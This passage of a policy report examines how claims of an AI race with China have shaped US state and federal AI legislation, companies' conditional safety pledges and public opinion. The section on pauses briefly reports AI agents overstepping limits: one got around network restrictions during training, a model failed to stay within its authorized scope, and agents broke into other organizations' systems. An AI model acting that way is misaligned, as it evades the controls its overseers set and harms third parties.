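Some opponents cited China, including Andreessen's firm on its campaign website. OpenAI made a milder version of the argument in a letter to the bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener. It said the federal government, not the states, should regulate frontier models because AI is important to American competitiveness and national security. OpenAI also warned that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California. Other opponents objected for reasons unrelated to foreign rivals. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li feared that the bill would harm university research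 and open-weight models, and Representative Nancy Pelosi wanted a law that helped small companies and academics.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it covered only the largest models, regardless of how people used them, and might give the public a false sense of security. He also noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. His veto message doesn't mention China, so it seems more likely that he worried about AI companies moving to Texas than about China taking the lead in AI.

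A year later Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's next attempt, which requires neither outside audits nor a shutdown capability. New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. Legislators had voted to ban the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign the bill only after they replaced the ban with publishing and reporting requirements. The act takes effect in January 2027.

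These laws are good evidence that talk of a race doesn't stop all regulation, but they are also the kind that slows developers least. One would expect such laws from legislators who feared slowing down, but also from legislators who had listened to companies complaining about costs, so the outcome doesn't show which explanation is right.

### Attempts to block state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, as part of a large budget bill. Supporters warned that without it the United States would lose the AI race to China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove the ban (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican who led the effort to remove it, wanted to keep state laws that protect children online and stop companies from imitating musicians'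 voices.

The vote is the clearest example of the argument failing. Many of the 99 senators believed America had to beat China, but evidently didn't think this required the states to stop making rules.

Trump tried again that November, writing that without one federal standard, "China will easily catch us in the AI race". When Congress left the ban out of its annual defense bill, he issued his December order on state AI laws. Its opening section describes a race with adversaries for supremacy, but its specific complaints are that state laws create 50 different sets of requirements, which are hard on start-ups, that some force ideological bias into models, and that some regulate business outside the state's borders. None of these complaints depends on competition with China.

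The order set up a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules override laws like Colorado's AI Act where they conflict, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). By then Colorado had replaced that law with a weaker one, while suits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI were still pending. Federal pressure may have contributed to the change, but Governor Jared Polis had expressed doubts about the original law's effect on business when he signed it in 2024.

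In Utah the White House intervened more directly. A Republican legislator, Doug Fiefia, had proposed a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. In February 2026 the White House told the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Fiefia has since defeated a sitting state senator in a primary and plans to bring the bill back.

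Incident reports in Utah probably wouldn't help China. The administration's reason may have been its general dislike of state rules, which the technology industry shares. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argues mainly about cost. It estimates that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of that is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster use of AI, and the estimate relies on the group's own assumptions. At a panel in December, the group's president, Matt Schruers, complained that some state laws require companies to check users' ages while limiting the data they may keep to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This is a reasonable argument for a national standard whether or not there is an AI race.

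### Federal bills in 2026

During 2026, the debate in Congress moved from whether to regulate AI to whether federal rules should replace state ones. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. More than 200 state lawmakers signed a letter opposing the override. Fiefia later called three years "a lifetime in AI."

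The following month Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan introduced part of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It proposes audits and transparency reports, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026), and would apply to developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development or use if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). This power is stronger than any in California's or New York's law.

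The original bill would have stopped states from adding their own rules on audits, transparency and incident reports. After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, Trahan rewrote it so that stricter state laws would survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that she also added disclosure and audit requirements for AI that helps build its successors, and that she may go ahead without Obernolte. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go further. They would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new federal agency exists to oversee it.

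None of these bills had become law by early December, and Trump can veto whatever the new Congress passes. Meanwhile, leaders of both parties in the House supported using the defense bill to add new limits on chip sales. According to Lau and colleagues, one proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. Fear of China has so far helped produce binding federal rules on what American companies may sell abroad, but no comparable rules on how safely they must develop AI.

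That could change, since politicians can also use the claim to support safety rules. In November, more than two dozen House members from both parties formed a caucus to curb AI's dangers without giving up American leadership. The idea resembles Amodei's. How much caution it allows will depend on what members do when the two aims conflict.

### Promises that depend on rivals

In 2023 Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophe without adequate protections. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, also read the old policy as a commitment to pause. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026.

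Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whether the company must delay depends partly on its competitors. The new rules apply once a model is "highly capable", which in AI research means able to compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. There are three main cases:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, but only while it believes it has a "significant lead".
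- Every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. Anthropic will match their precautions, and delay if it needs time to do so.
- A competitor is close behind and careless. Anthropic makes no promise to delay.

People who talk about a race have the third case in mind, and it is the one in which a pause would have the greatest downsides. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the one that paused could no longer do useful safety research. It admitted that this had not yet happened. This is Bessent's argument about China, applied to companies instead of countries.

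The lead in this policy is Anthropic's lead over every other company, not the United States' lead over China. If chip controls put China two years behind but OpenAI stayed only two months behind, Anthropic would still have no significant lead and would not have to wait.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change in a post announcing it. First, tests had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but that didn't prove they were dangerous, and laboratory trials took so long that newer models were out before the results. Second, there was an "anti-regulatory political climate", in which the federal government now put competitiveness first. Third, no single company could provide some of the strictest safeguards, such as protection against the most capable government hackers.

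Only the second reason has much to do with the claim, since the other two would apply even if every frontier company were American. Anthropic had contributed to the climate the second reason describes. In March 2025 it told the White House that it supported efforts to "maintain and strengthen America's dominance" in AI.

Critics put more weight on commercial pressure. The Wall Street Journal explained Anthropic's change as a response to competition, which Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought was oversimplified but not wrong. He reported that many outsiders saw a broken commitment. In Anthropic's defense, earlier versions of the policy had warned that it might relax its rules if other developers did not adopt similar ones. But Anthropic had not said that it would, and people had reason to take the promise at face value. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*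 of July 2026 softens the change by adding that the company would "strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances.

OpenAI adopted a conditional rule earlier, in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. It may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the danger has changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to remain more protective than the other developer. Either a Chinese or an American company could trigger this provision by publishing a dangerous open-weight model.

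OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that if a careful, well-intentioned project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. The 2025 framework, by contrast, allows weaker safeguards in response to a careless rival and has no equivalent provision for a rival that takes more care.

### Pauses without a pledge

OpenAI's actions in 2026 are the strongest evidence that companies sometimes choose caution despite competition. After the Hugging Face incident in July, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28, according to its own account in "Path to Astra". It paused again in September after an agent got around network restrictions during training. This pause covered all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools, the Press Trust of India reported.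 Later that month, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to Reuters.

OpenAI did all this while Anthropic and Google were competing hard with it and Trump was telling the industry to win. Anthropic's six-week training delay is similar evidence, because the company's revised policy did not obviously require it.

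But OpenAI stopped only after accidents. According to Parrack, it has notified more than 100 organizations about misbehaving agents. It also had commercial reasons to avoid another incident, since customers and courts punish a company whose products break into other people's systems. Those incentives may work less well for a danger that hasn't yet hurt anyone. OpenAI also decided for itself when to resume. Good behavior after an accident is a poor substitute for a pledge made in advance, which is useful mainly because it binds a company when stopping looks expensive and the danger is still uncertain.

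The administration's position also shifted slightly. On September 29, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, and Amodei credits the accord with advocating steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but nobody can enforce it in court. The same day, he vowed never to "stifle" AI.

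So the claim has not led this government to reject safety measures altogether, but the government still resists giving a regulator the power to make an American company wait. That power would matter most if a company were unwilling to wait on its own.

### What the public thinks

Politicians sometimes speak as though voters demand an AI race. In June 2018, the political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran an early test of how people respond to the idea. They surveyed 2,000 American adults and published the results the next year in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*. They told every respondent that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. One randomly chosen group read nothing more. The others read one of three messages: that America should invest heavily to stay ahead, that an arms race could lead to catastrophic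 war, or that the two countries shared a common humanity and should avoid such a war.

Respondents then judged two statements. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The second was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages. On average people weakly agreed with both, and their answers to the two were almost unrelated (correlation −0.05). Of those who wanted cooperation, 29 percent also wanted more military investment. People who had read about the risk of war favored cooperation over investment by a significant margin, while the message about staying ahead had no comparable effect.

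The experiment suggests that many Americans didn't see racing and cooperating as alternatives. It is weaker evidence about whether talk of a race makes people more hawkish, because even the comparison group had heard that a race was beginning. It also took place eight years ago, before most people had used a chatbot.

Later polls asked more directly about speed. In June 2024 the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution, had YouGov ask voters whether they preferred moving as fast as possible to get extremely powerful AI first or a careful approach that kept dangerous tools from adversaries. Three-quarters of Republicans and the same share of Democrats chose the careful approach. The wording favored that choice, since few people want terrorists and foreign enemies to have dangerous tools.

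In 2025 Gallup found that 80 percent of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, while 9 percent preferred speed with fewer rules. Gallup ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt founded to continue the work of his commission. The group strongly wants the United States to win the AI race, so the result is hard to dismiss as the work of safety campaigners. But in this question Gallup didn't ask whether people would accept a Chinese lead in exchange for safety. Someone who believed that a slowdown would let China take the lead might answer differently.

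In one exit poll from the November 2026 elections, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring. Voters also approved more than 40 local or state measures to restrict data centers. Many of them may have been thinking about electricity bills, so the vote isn't a clear mandate for safety testing. Trump and several technology companies had spent two years emphasizing the need to beat China, but the vote suggests that this did not persuade most of those voters to accept the data centers that winning would require.
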